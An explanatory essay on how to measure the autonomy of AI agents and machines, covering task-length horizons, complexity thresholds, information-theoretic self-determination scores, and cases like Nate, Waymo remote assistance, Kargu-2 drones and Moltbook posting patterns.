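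The estimate for Opus 4.5 was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours (Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*). The uncertainty grows with the horizon because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take on them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* makes this point about a later estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

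METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

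The same update found much weaker results on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A one-week horizon therefore applies mainly to self-contained software work that a computer can mark, and an agent's horizon may be far shorter on other tasks.

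### The most complex task above a threshold

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, object to human time as a measure of difficulty because it also depends on how able the people are. They count steps instead. Their method takes the record of an agent's clicks and commands and groups it into meaningful steps, and a task's complexity is the number of its smallest steps. Editing a document's layout and theme, for example, might consist of adjusting the title fonts and switching the colours, which gives a complexity of 2. An agent's autonomy is then the highest complexity at which it succeeds often enough:

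Autonomy = max {k | SR(k) ≥ H}

Here k is task complexity, SR(k) is the share of tasks at that complexity that the agent completes, and H is the success rate the user requires. Like the time horizon, this measures capacity for autonomy, and Wang and colleagues call it a capability boundary.

The table gives invented results for two agents that each attempt 20 tasks at every complexity.

| Complexity | Agent A | Agent B |
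|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 85% |
| 2 | 95% | 85% |
| 3 | 85% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 80% |
| 5 | 50% | 55% |
| 6 | 35% | 60% |

If H is 90%, agent A is at level 2 and agent B has no level. If H is 80%, A is at level 3 and B is at level 4, so the ranking reverses. If H is 60%, A is at level 4 and B is at level 6. The formula takes the highest complexity at which an agent passes, so B's failure to reach 60% at complexity 5 has no effect. Requiring an agent to pass at every lower complexity too would put B at level 4.

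B's result at complexity 6 may also be luck, since B completed 12 tasks there and 11 at complexity 5. Wang and colleagues say an agent should exceed the threshold with statistical confidence. For a tester to be 95% confident that an agent's true success rate is above 60%, the agent would need to complete at least 17 of 20 tasks. By that standard A is at level 3 and B only at level 2, so A is ahead again.

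Wang and colleagues tested their complexity scale by asking a language model to compare pairs of tasks at neighbouring levels. The model rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. The scale leaves out how much a task's steps depend on one another, which Wang and colleagues say is difficult to estimate from benchmark descriptions. Ten unrelated chores therefore count the same as ten stages of debugging in which each repair reveals the next fault. METR avoids this problem by requiring a task to be one coherent unit, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task.

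Wang and colleagues applied the measure to existing benchmark runs and found that success in software engineering dropped sharply as task complexity rose. Few tasks outside computing, business and office work had a complexity above 6, so the benchmarks could not have shown high autonomy in other fields even if the agents had it.

One recommendation for a task too complex for an agent is to split it into simpler ones. This could help, but the success rates multiply, so an agent that completes each of five independent subtasks 80% of the time will complete all five only 33% of the time, unless somebody checks its work along the way. If a person splits the task, they have also done part of the planning.

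### Unaided research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) covers the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents, grouped by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

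These figures measure exercised autonomy, counting only tasks in which the agent succeeded. They do not directly measure capacity, because the 54% of shorter tasks that agents did not complete unaided include some that they completed with help they may not have needed. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention. That report used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, so the rates also depend on which tasks the classifier could judge.

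OpenAI cautions that some of the increase may come from a change in which tasks the researchers choose to delegate. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and raised the share of monitoring from a quarter to a half, the overall success rate would rise from 38.5% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. Using a fixed set of tasks would prevent this, but the results would no longer show what people actually use agents for.

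METR's 50% horizon for the best models is about a working week, while OpenAI's agents complete slightly under half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Those tasks are more than ten times shorter than METR's horizon. Part of the gap probably comes from OpenAI counting every intervention against the agent, and part from the tasks. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, whereas a researcher's request may depend on earlier conversations or on knowing the company's code. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It would be a mistake for an employer to assume that agents can be left alone with week-long jobs, at least for work like OpenAI's.

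## Autonomy as self-determination

The files and messages an AI agent reads may determine almost everything it does, even if it finishes a week's work without human help. Measures of self-determination also count those influences as outside direction. They are based on how much a system's own past helps predict what it will do next, when the observer already knows what has been happening around it.

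### Uncertainty in bits

To turn this into a number, an observer needs a way to measure uncertainty. Information theory measures it as entropy, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit before it lands, and a coin that always lands heads has none, because nobody needs to watch it land. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is in between, at about 0.47 bits. The general formula is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

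To calculate Shannon entropy, one multiplies each outcome's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign.

Learning one thing often reduces uncertainty about another, and mutual information is the size of that reduction. Conditional mutual information is the reduction for someone who already knows a third thing. For example, a wet umbrella in the hall is good evidence of rain to someone in a windowless office, but it adds nothing for a colleague who is looking out at the downpour. In symbols:

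I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Here X is the rain, Y is the umbrella and Z is the view from the window. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the rain that remains after looking out, and H(X | Y, Z) is what remains after also seeing the umbrella.

### Predicting a system from its own state

Bertschinger and colleagues' measure, from *Autonomy*, is the conditional mutual information between a system's next state and its present one, given the history of its environment:

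Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

Sₙ is the state of the system at step n, Eₙ is the state of its environment, and m is the number of earlier environment steps the observer takes into account. The calculation starts with how uncertain an observer who knows only the environment is about the system's next state. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) explains this quantity as "non-heteronomy", meaning that the environment does not determine the system. The observer then subtracts the uncertainty that remains after also learning the system's present state, so that pure randomness does not count as self-determination.

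Four devices show how this works. Each has one light that is either on or off. Each device's entire environment is a lamp next to it, which a fair coin flip turns on or off every second.

| Device | Uncertainty for someone who knows the lamp's history | Uncertainty after also learning the device's present state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the lamp one second later | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
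| Tosses its own fair coin every second | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Sets its light at random at the start and keeps it | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Starts at random, then alternates every second | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The copying device follows its environment completely. The coin-tossing device is independent of its environment, but its present state doesn't help predict the next one. The other two devices score 1 bit, the maximum for a device with two states.

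### Why a memory and a clock score highest

The device that keeps its light is a one-bit memory, and the one that alternates is a very simple clock. Few people would call either autonomous, but both score well because the measure depends only on whether a system's state carries information from one moment to the next, as any memory's does. In a later summary of *Autonomy*, Bertschinger reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

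Counting memory towards autonomy has some merit, because memory lets a robotaxi slow down for a cyclist it can no longer see. But the score depends on how far back the observer's record of the street goes. The car's memory of the cyclist raises the score if the record covers only the last two seconds, but adds nothing if the record covers the last minute and so includes the cyclist. With a long enough history, Albantakis warns, the measure may capture only random noise inside the system. Albantakis would discount memory for some purposes, but not altogether, because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings.

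A clock's score also depends on its display. One that shows only the hour has 12 states and scores about 3.6 bits, while one that shows hours and minutes has 720 states and scores about 9.5, as long as nothing nearby reveals the time. In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) applied the measure to AI agents that learn by trial and error. To compare agents, they divided the score by all the information that an agent and its environment together provide about the agent's next state. Both clocks and the one-bit memory would then score 100%.

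The score also depends on the random start. If the one-bit memory always started with its light off, there would be no uncertainty about its state and its score would drop to 0, although the device would work the same way. In one of Ingel and colleagues' experiments, random starting states changed the scores considerably, at least in the first half of training.

Getting better at a task can also reduce self-determination. In the same experiment, an agent collected food from the corners of a five-by-five grid, and its state was the set of corners it was heading for. When uneaten food rarely disappeared, the best strategy was always to go after it. By the end of training the agent did this, so anyone who knew where the food was could predict where the agent would head. The agent's state added nothing unique to that prediction.

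Another experiment showed how much the environment affects the score. Agents had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols, which Ingel and colleagues hid from them some of the time. When they hid it half the time or less, the agents' own states provided only a small share of the information about their next states. When they hid it more often, the agents had to rely on memory, and their own states provided most of that information. Where the pattern was usually hidden, agents whose states provided more unique information tended to do better when the researchers sometimes showed them the wrong symbol. The score is therefore of some practical use as a sign of how well an agent copes with faulty input.

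### When a system changes its surroundings

The measure works well when a system cannot influence its environment, but most machines that people want to classify do. For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues ignore the environment and use the mutual information between consecutive states, A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ). When system and environment influence each other, a recording may not show which measure is right.

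Suppose a robot's light and a screen on the wall always show the same colour, which is red in some runs and green in others. The robot might keep its colour while the screen copies it, or the screen might keep its colour while the robot copies it. The recordings would be identical, so each measure has the same value in both cases. Aₘ is 0 because the screen's present colour is enough to predict the robot's next colour. A* is 1 bit because the robot's present colour predicts it equally well.

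Bertschinger and colleagues also define a causal version of their measure, which removes this ambiguity. It uses the probabilities that would result from setting the states directly, instead of the observed probabilities. If someone turns the robot's light green while the screen is red, a robot that keeps its own colour will stay green, and a robot that copies the screen will go back to red. The causal score is 1 bit for the first robot and 0 for the second. Calculating it requires knowing how the system and its environment interact, which a bystander rarely does.

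A push-button lamp is a problem even for the causal version. Each press turns the lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. If somebody tosses a coin every second to decide whether to press the button, neither the lamp's present state nor the button alone helps predict the lamp's next state, but together they determine it. A* is 0, while Aₘ is 1 bit, the same as for the simple clock, even though the lamp changes only when somebody presses the button.

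Ingel and colleagues separate the information that comes only from combining two sources from the information that the system's own state provides by itself. They suspect autonomy has more to do with the latter, and by that standard the lamp scores 0. Researchers have proposed several ways to separate the two kinds of information but have not settled on one.

Whoever measures autonomy also has to decide what counts as the system. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) shows that both Aₘ and A* rise or stay the same as the system's boundary widens. In biology, it proposes finding the limits of an individual by widening the boundary until the score stops rising. A company could also raise a product's score by counting its remote staff as part of the system.

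### Prediction errors instead of states

Aₘ is awkward for quantities such as speed, which do not come in a few separate states. Anil Seth of the University of Sussex proposed a measure for such data, called G-autonomy, in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010). The G stands for Granger causality, a method from economics in which one series of measurements "causes" another if it helps predict it. To calculate G-autonomy, an observer predicts a variable from the past of its environment, then predicts it again with the variable's own past included, and compares the errors:

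G-autonomy = ln (variance of the errors without the system's own past / variance of the errors with it)

Suppose an observer predicts a delivery van's speed from the traffic around it and is typically wrong by 2 km/h. Adding the van's own recent speeds reduces the typical error to 1 km/h. The variances are the squares of these errors, 4 and 1, so the van's G-autonomy is ln(4/1), or about 1.39. If the van's recent speeds had not improved the prediction, the ratio of the variances would have been 1 and the score 0.

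G-autonomy is related to the measure in bits. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, note that when all the data follow bell curves, Granger causality is exactly twice a matching quantity from information theory. G-autonomy is likewise twice the conditional mutual information. The van's G-autonomy of ln 4 therefore corresponds to ln 2, or 1 bit, which equals the value for the one-bit memory.

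Much of the van's G-autonomy could come from inertia, which is a reason to doubt its score. A heavy vehicle cannot change speed much in a second, so its speed a moment ago is a good guide to its speed now, whoever is driving.

Seth tested the measure on a simulation of predators and prey, in which evolutionary adaptation raised G-autonomy. Real recordings are harder to analyse. The software package that calculates the score requires data whose mean and variance do not change over time, according to its manual, *Granger Causal Connectivity Analysis* (Seth, 2011). Data from a van that leaves a town for a motorway would violate this condition. The number of past measurements used in the prediction can also change the result, so Seth advises trying several values.

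Another problem, which Barrett and colleagues point out, is that a variable with G-autonomy seems to lose it when an exact duplicate is added to the variables around it. If two vans always drove at the same speed, each one's speed would be predictable from the other's, so neither would appear autonomous by itself, though the two together still would.

### Seconds and hours

The result also depends on how often the observer looks. Bown and Martin (2012), in *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems*, compare an ordinary car with a driverless one. In an ordinary car, the driver's hand and foot movements are good predictors of what the car does next. In a driverless one, the passenger may be on the phone while the car goes from 0 to 30 km/h in four seconds. The car's own past helps an observer predict its speed and the phone call doesn't, so the car looks autonomous.

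The same car appears only to follow instructions when it is observed every half hour over an afternoon. The passenger sends it to a café, a school, the shops and then home, and at each observation it is where the passenger told it to go. If the passenger is equally likely to choose any of the four places, an observer who does not know the instruction has 2 bits of uncertainty about where the car will be. Knowing the instruction removes both bits and leaves no uncertainty for the car's own past to reduce, so the car's score is 0.

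Bown and Martin change both the timescale and the variables between the two comparisons. The first uses speed and the passenger's activity, and the second uses location and the passenger's instructions. The choice of variables would matter even if the timescale stayed the same, because knowing that the passenger is on the phone would not help an observer predict the car's location at any interval. The two scores describe different functions, so neither is wrong, but an assessor would have to report the variables and the interval used for each.

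An automatic hand drier is an easier case. It gets the same score as a drier with a button, because in both cases a person's hands predict when the drier will blow. The automatic drier may seem more autonomous because it senses people's hands and responds, but Bown and Martin point out that the sensor does exactly the same job as the button.

Their tape player is a harder case. It keeps playing regardless of what a musician beside it plays, and what it plays next depends on its position on the tape. By this measure, it might have more autonomy than a good improviser, who listens and responds to the other players.

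Bown and Martin reply, in part, that a completely predictable system should not count as autonomous. This condition would exclude the tape, because anyone who has played it often enough knows what comes next. It would also exclude the simple clock and the one-bit memory, but it is easy to satisfy. A one-bit memory that flips at random 11% of the time satisfies it and still scores 0.5 bits. Bown and Martin also concede that a tape could be so long and varied that it was no more predictable than a real musician.

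They quote a stricter condition from Bertschinger and colleagues, who require an adaptive system to be able to pursue different objectives in the same environment. That would rule out the tape player, but an observer would then have to work out a system's objectives from its behaviour.

Bown and Martin's other reply is to record different variables, such as which tape is in the machine, whether it is playing and how loud it is. A person sets all three, so the tape player has no autonomy in these respects. This reply seems better because it identifies what the person controls, but it depends on knowing that the machine is a tape player. Someone who heard the music through a wall would not know which variables to choose. Bown and Martin conclude that judgements of autonomy improve with knowledge of how a system works inside.

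A record of a system's behaviour can also omit the most important event, such as the system's destruction. Bertschinger and colleagues applied their measure to gliders, small patterns that move across the grid in the Game of Life, a computer simulation. According to Bown and Martin, a glider crossing open space is critical to predicting its own future, so it has measurable autonomy. However, most collisions destroy the glider, and a record of its states does not include its absence. Similarly, an observer who scored a delivery robot only while it was running might miss the accident that disabled it.

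### Evolved agents on a navigation task

Albantakis compared the observational and causal versions of the measure on simulated agents. Each agent had up to four internal units between its sensors and its motors, and had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. In the simplest version of the task, each symbol always meant the same turn. In another, the meanings of two symbols varied at random from trial to trial, so agents could benefit from working out and remembering the current meanings. The last version had four such symbols.

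Albantakis ran 50 separate simulations of evolution for each version, 150 in all, and took one agent from the end of each simulation. The analysis covers only the 97 agents that completed every path.

| Version of the task | Agents that completed every path | Observational score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed meanings | 50 of 50 | Near 0 bits, little variation | Lower overall, wide variation |
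| Two symbols, varying meanings | 31 of 50 | About 1 bit, little variation | Higher overall, wide variation |
| Four symbols, varying meanings | 16 of 50 | About 1 bit, little variation | Higher overall, wide variation |

The observational score is Aₘ computed with four steps of sensor readings in place of the environment. The single bit on the two-symbol task is probably the agent's memory of which symbol means left in the current trial. Four symbols could have required more memory than two, but no successful agent used both of the sensors that carried the symbols.

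For the causal score, Albantakis used the probabilities that would result from setting an agent to each of its possible states equally often, including states it might never enter on a path. Agents that had evolved for the same task differed widely on this score. Across all agents, the correlation between the causal and observational scores was 0.70. Much of that correlation probably comes from differences between tasks, since the observational score hardly varied within a task.

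Passively observing these agents is therefore a good way to learn how much memory a task requires, but a poor way to learn how far a particular agent's internal mechanism determines its next state. Two agents that do the same job might have almost equal observational scores even if their causal scores are far apart.

Even the observational score, which Albantakis obtained without disturbing the agents, uses the states of their internal units as well as their motors, so a bystander could not record everything it requires. The calculation also needs a lot of data, because four on-off sensors have 65,536 possible histories over four steps. A robotaxi's cameras have far more, so an observer would first have to reduce the street to a few features, and the choice of features would affect the score.

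The experiment does not establish that systems with identical behaviour can differ in their degree of autonomy. The 97 agents were similarly successful but did not all behave in the same way. Two of the 16 agents on the four-symbol task completed the paths without using the turn symbols, and agents could also make up for a lack of memory by taking extra steps. Some of the variation in the causal scores may therefore correspond to differences in movement that a careful observer could have recorded.

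Albantakis argues that two systems with equivalent behaviour may still differ widely in autonomy. This follows if autonomy depends on a system's mechanism, as it does in the causal measure. The comparison of these agents does not test the claim, because a test would need agents that make the same moves in every situation but have different internal networks.

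## What behaviour alone cannot establish

Albantakis looked for hidden differences between similar systems in their internal networks. An observer can also miss something outside the machine, such as a person who secretly runs it or stands ready to stop it. These people matter when autonomy means independence from human direction, where "outside" covers everyone beyond the product's own hardware and software. They are the basis of a general argument against behavioural measures:

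1. Two systems can behave alike throughout any finite record.
2. A hidden person may be running one of them, or it may have a supervisor who would step in but never had to.
3. Such a system differs in autonomy from one that runs alone.
4. The record therefore does not fix a system's level of autonomy.

SAE's claim that no set of tests can verify a level depends on rare failures, but this argument would apply even to a system that never failed.

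### Which premises hold

Whether the first premise holds depends on how detailed the record is. A person could have chosen any route that a delivery robot takes, so a map of its trips is always compatible with a remote driver. A recording of its motors might show corrections too fast for any person to make, but that would rule out a human operator only for that function.

The third premise is clearly true when a robot has a hidden operator. If a remote worker chooses the robot's every turn, the robot exercises hardly any autonomy, whatever a bystander thinks.

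A supervisor who never intervenes is less of a problem for behavioural measures. Suppose two robots each make 500 deliveries without help. One works alone, and the other has a supervisor who watches and could take over the steering but never does. Both robots exercised the same autonomy on those trips because nobody intervened, but they differ in granted autonomy because the supervisor can overrule one of them. The record can therefore support an accurate score for exercised autonomy, but it doesn't show how much autonomy each robot was granted.

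A record of behaviour can be evidence of a system's level of autonomy, even though it cannot prove it. Suppose a supervisor would typically take over on one trip in 200, and an observer would notice any takeover. The chance of 500 trips without a takeover would be about 8% with a supervisor and 100% without one. After seeing such a record, an observer who started with even odds should be about 92% confident that nobody is supervising. But if a supervisor would take over only once in 100,000 trips, the chance of the same record with a supervisor would be 99.5%, and the 500 trips would be almost worthless as evidence.

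### Nate's purchasing assistants

In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. The app offered to complete purchases on any shop's website with a single tap. Saniger told investors that AI did this without human intervention, except in unusual cases. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the app automated effectively none of these purchases, and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed them by hand. These are allegations, and the office noted that Saniger was presumed innocent.

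If the allegations are true, a customer tapped to buy and received an order confirmation, just as they would have with a working AI. Prosecutors also allege that in late 2021 Nate's engineers built simple bots to handle some purchases. Two customers might therefore have had the same experience even though a bot placed one order and a person placed the other.

Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told employees to keep the rate secret. An investor who had seen the dashboard would not have needed to infer the rate from the system's behaviour. Outsiders could also learn the truth from people who knew it. Fortune (2025) notes that the indictment came after a 2022 report in The Information that the company used human labour.

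A suspicious investor could also have arranged for several thousand orders to arrive at once. Software can often handle such a surge with more servers, whereas a few hundred people would soon have had a backlog.

### Remote help for robotaxis

A surge of this kind exposed some of the human help behind Waymo's robotaxis in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that some answers came late. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights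 flashing.

The blackout showed that the cars sometimes wait for help from people, but not how much those people decide. Staff numbers put a rough upper limit on that. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistance workers are on duty worldwide at any time. If they served 2,000 cars, each worker would have about 29, which is far too many to steer but manageable if the workers only answer occasional questions.

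Waymo told US senator Ed Markey that it had never used remote driving to perform driving tasks. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that some US staff could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph but had done so only in training. Koopman (2026) insists in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis have remote drivers. Part of this dispute is about the word "driver", since Waymo agrees that its staff advise cars during trips. Logs of how often this advice changes what a car does could settle the factual part.

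Outsiders mostly have to ask the companies for such information. Senator Markey sent 14 questions to seven operators in February 2026. His office later reported that every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. If a car follows bad advice that it would otherwise have rejected, the remote worker made that decision, even though the car did all the steering.

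### Drones in Libya

In Libya, outside investigators had neither logs nor staff numbers. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that, in an offensive that began in March 2020, forces allied with the Tripoli government used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" to hunt down retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand or let it steer itself by machine vision.

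The Panel wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. This describes a capability and doesn't establish whether any of the weapons attacked without a link. The Panel also gave no evidence for the programming, and the annex it cites on the Kargu-2 is an infographic about the weapon.

Specialists drew different conclusions from this passage. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article that quotes two of them. Zak Kallenborn thinks the report heavily implies that the weapons chose targets using machine learning. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepts that the Kargu-2 can work autonomously but says we do not know whether it did. He adds that the same fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to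 any one weapon. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) gives a third version from Turkish military sources, in which the drones flew to the area by themselves but people made the decision to strike.

Kallenborn agrees that watching a Kargu-2 would not show whether the weapon was operating autonomously, because it looks exactly the same in either mode. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he adds that we know the weapon can attack people autonomously but not whether anyone used it that way. If the two modes really look identical, footage of an attack is no evidence of which one the operator chose. The clean record in the case of the 500 deliveries was better evidence, because it at least changed the odds.

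Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French commentary, notes that the Panel collected its evidence mostly from a distance, largely from testimony and social media. It argues that without sensors that could intercept radio communications, it is hard to see how anyone could establish that the drones were fully autonomous. If a good receiver had picked up no signal in the last minute before a strike, a pilot was probably not choosing the target at that point. A signal would be harder to interpret, because the operator might have been steering, or just watching the video and ready to call off the attack.

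In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute at West Point, 2021), the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu considers the debate over the drone's autonomy misguided from a humanitarian point of view, because commanders must obey the laws of war whether or not it operates autonomously. That is a reason to care less about the weapon's level of autonomy, but a treaty that banned only unsupervised attacks would still depend on determining that level.

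### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and made headlines when its agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness and start a religion about crustaceans. But people could prompt their agents to post, and a security flaw let them post as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous accounts from human-prompted ones by how regularly they posted, which anyone can record.

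The software behind the agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore calculated each account's coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap between posts

An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2, while one with gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours has the same mean gap but a CoV above 1.4. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had posted the required five times, so Li could not classify the other 82%. Of the 9,838, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% counted as human-influenced, and the others fell in between. Li also traced six viral topics to their first appearance and found that none began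 with a clearly autonomous account.

Regular posting is a sign of automation, but not of autonomy, since an alarm clock is regular too. A test for regularity may even count against an agent that makes its own decisions. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts each time with probability p. The coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between its posts is then √(1 − p). If it always posts, its CoV is 0. If it finds something worth posting half the time, its CoV is 0.71, and Li's method cannot classify it. The method counts it as autonomous only if its CoV is below 0.5, which means posting more than three times out of four.

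Some of the regular accounts may have been simple scripts rather than agents following the platform's schedule. Accounts that Li classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours, whereas an agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time would post only six times a day.

Li's main validation comes from a security breach that took the site offline. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, although the study's start and end times are almost 68 hours apart. Afterwards, every agent needed a new login. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li takes this as confirmation that people returned first. But Li also reports a high autonomous share, 47.9%, in the days after the restart, and explains it by saying that scheduled agents needed no manual set-up and returned before people did.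 The two figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations contradict each other. If a person had to log each agent back in, an early return mainly shows that the account had an attentive owner.

Li also had no accounts of known status to check the method against, and found no significant association between the timing of an account's posts and either their content or the owner's profile. The percentages are therefore better evidence of posting habits than of autonomy.

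Another study of the same site shows how badly irregular timing can mislead. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the most active accounts and classified 99 as irregular, yet their median gaps were all under four minutes. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, so nobody typed them by hand. The study counts comments and uses a lower cut-off than Li, so it does not directly refute Li's figures. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes similar speed in an account called eudaemon_0, which produced pairs of comments, each at least 500 characters long, within thousandths of a second.

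Such speed rules out a human typing each post, but a human may still be directing the agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some owners may give their agents much more latitude than others. If an owner orders an agent to praise a cryptocurrency every two seconds, the posting is automated, but the owner chose the subject.

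An observer can combine timing with other signs of automation. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of an online marketplace, looked for bursts of posts, reused templates and callback addresses, which let software receive replies. One account posted 20 job offers with a median gap of 28 seconds. The study reasonably treats several signs together as stronger evidence of automation than any one alone. But a person could write a single script that produces all of them, so they are weak evidence of who chose the jobs.

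### Probing a system

Longer observation does not help distinguish two systems that keep behaving alike. Probing can separate them by creating a situation in which they would behave differently. Albantakis's causal scores similarly separated agents that had scored almost equally under passive observation.

One option is to add a one-second delay, on a closed track, to the connection between a car and its remote staff. If the staff are steering, the car will start to weave because every correction arrives late. If they only answer the car's questions, it will drive as before and wait a second longer for each answer.

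Cutting the link between a system and its operator completely is a simpler test, but the result is harder to interpret. A self-driving car may stop when it loses its connection because its maker programmed it to, and a tester could mistake this for dependence on a remote driver. A drone that flies on after losing its link may be choosing its own targets, or it may only be completing its last order.

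Changing a system's surroundings can reveal a supervisor who has not yet intervened. A tester could send a delivery robot towards a dummy on the pavement, in conditions where any attentive supervisor would take over. An intervention would show that the robot has a supervisor. If nobody intervenes, there may be no supervisor, the supervisor may have been away, or the supervisor may have trusted the robot to stop in time. Several unannounced trials at different hours would make the last two explanations less likely, but the result would still apply only to situations like those in the trials.

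A tester can also change what a system's actions achieve. Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their way of choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's air conditioner with a heater. The thermostat still switches the machine on whenever the room is too warm, even though this now makes the room hotter. Its policy hasn't changed, so by this test it is not an agent. A robot with its left and right motors swapped would pass if it learned to steer the other way.

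Formally, the definition uses a causal model with added "mechanism" variables, which represent the rules by which one thing affects another. The tester changes the rule that links an action to its result, then checks whether the system's rule for choosing actions changes too. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that this gives a yes-or-no answer to what is probably a matter of degree, and that the same situation can contain an agent when modelled with mechanism variables but not when modelled without them. It proposes a continuous measure instead.

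The test is also weak as a measure of independence from people, because a hidden operator would pass it. If a shop's "buy" button had started emptying the basket, one of Nate's alleged contractors would have noticed and looked for another way to pay, while a simple bot would have kept clicking. Adapting would then have been evidence that a person was involved. A tester can address this by cutting the link before swapping the robot's motors. If the robot still learns to steer, the adaptation must be happening on board.

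### Inspecting the code

Another approach is to score an agent's code without observing its behaviour. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* does this with the orchestration code, which connects a language model to its tools and its user. It scores the agent's impact, meaning the consequences of what the agent can do, and human oversight of the agent. Cihon and colleagues tried this on AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building AI agents.

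| Attribute | Part of the score | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Impact | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Impact | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Can reach the internet and the computer it runs on |
| Orchestration | Oversight | Fixed sequence of interactions between agents | No limit on interactions |
| Human in the loop | Oversight | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
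| Observability | Oversight | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

Each attribute also has a middle level. Scoring mostly involves looking up settings. For example, one AutoGen setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never.

Three researchers scored ten applications built on AutoGen. Eight reached the highest level for actions and seven for not consulting the user. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that the framework's settings do not cover.

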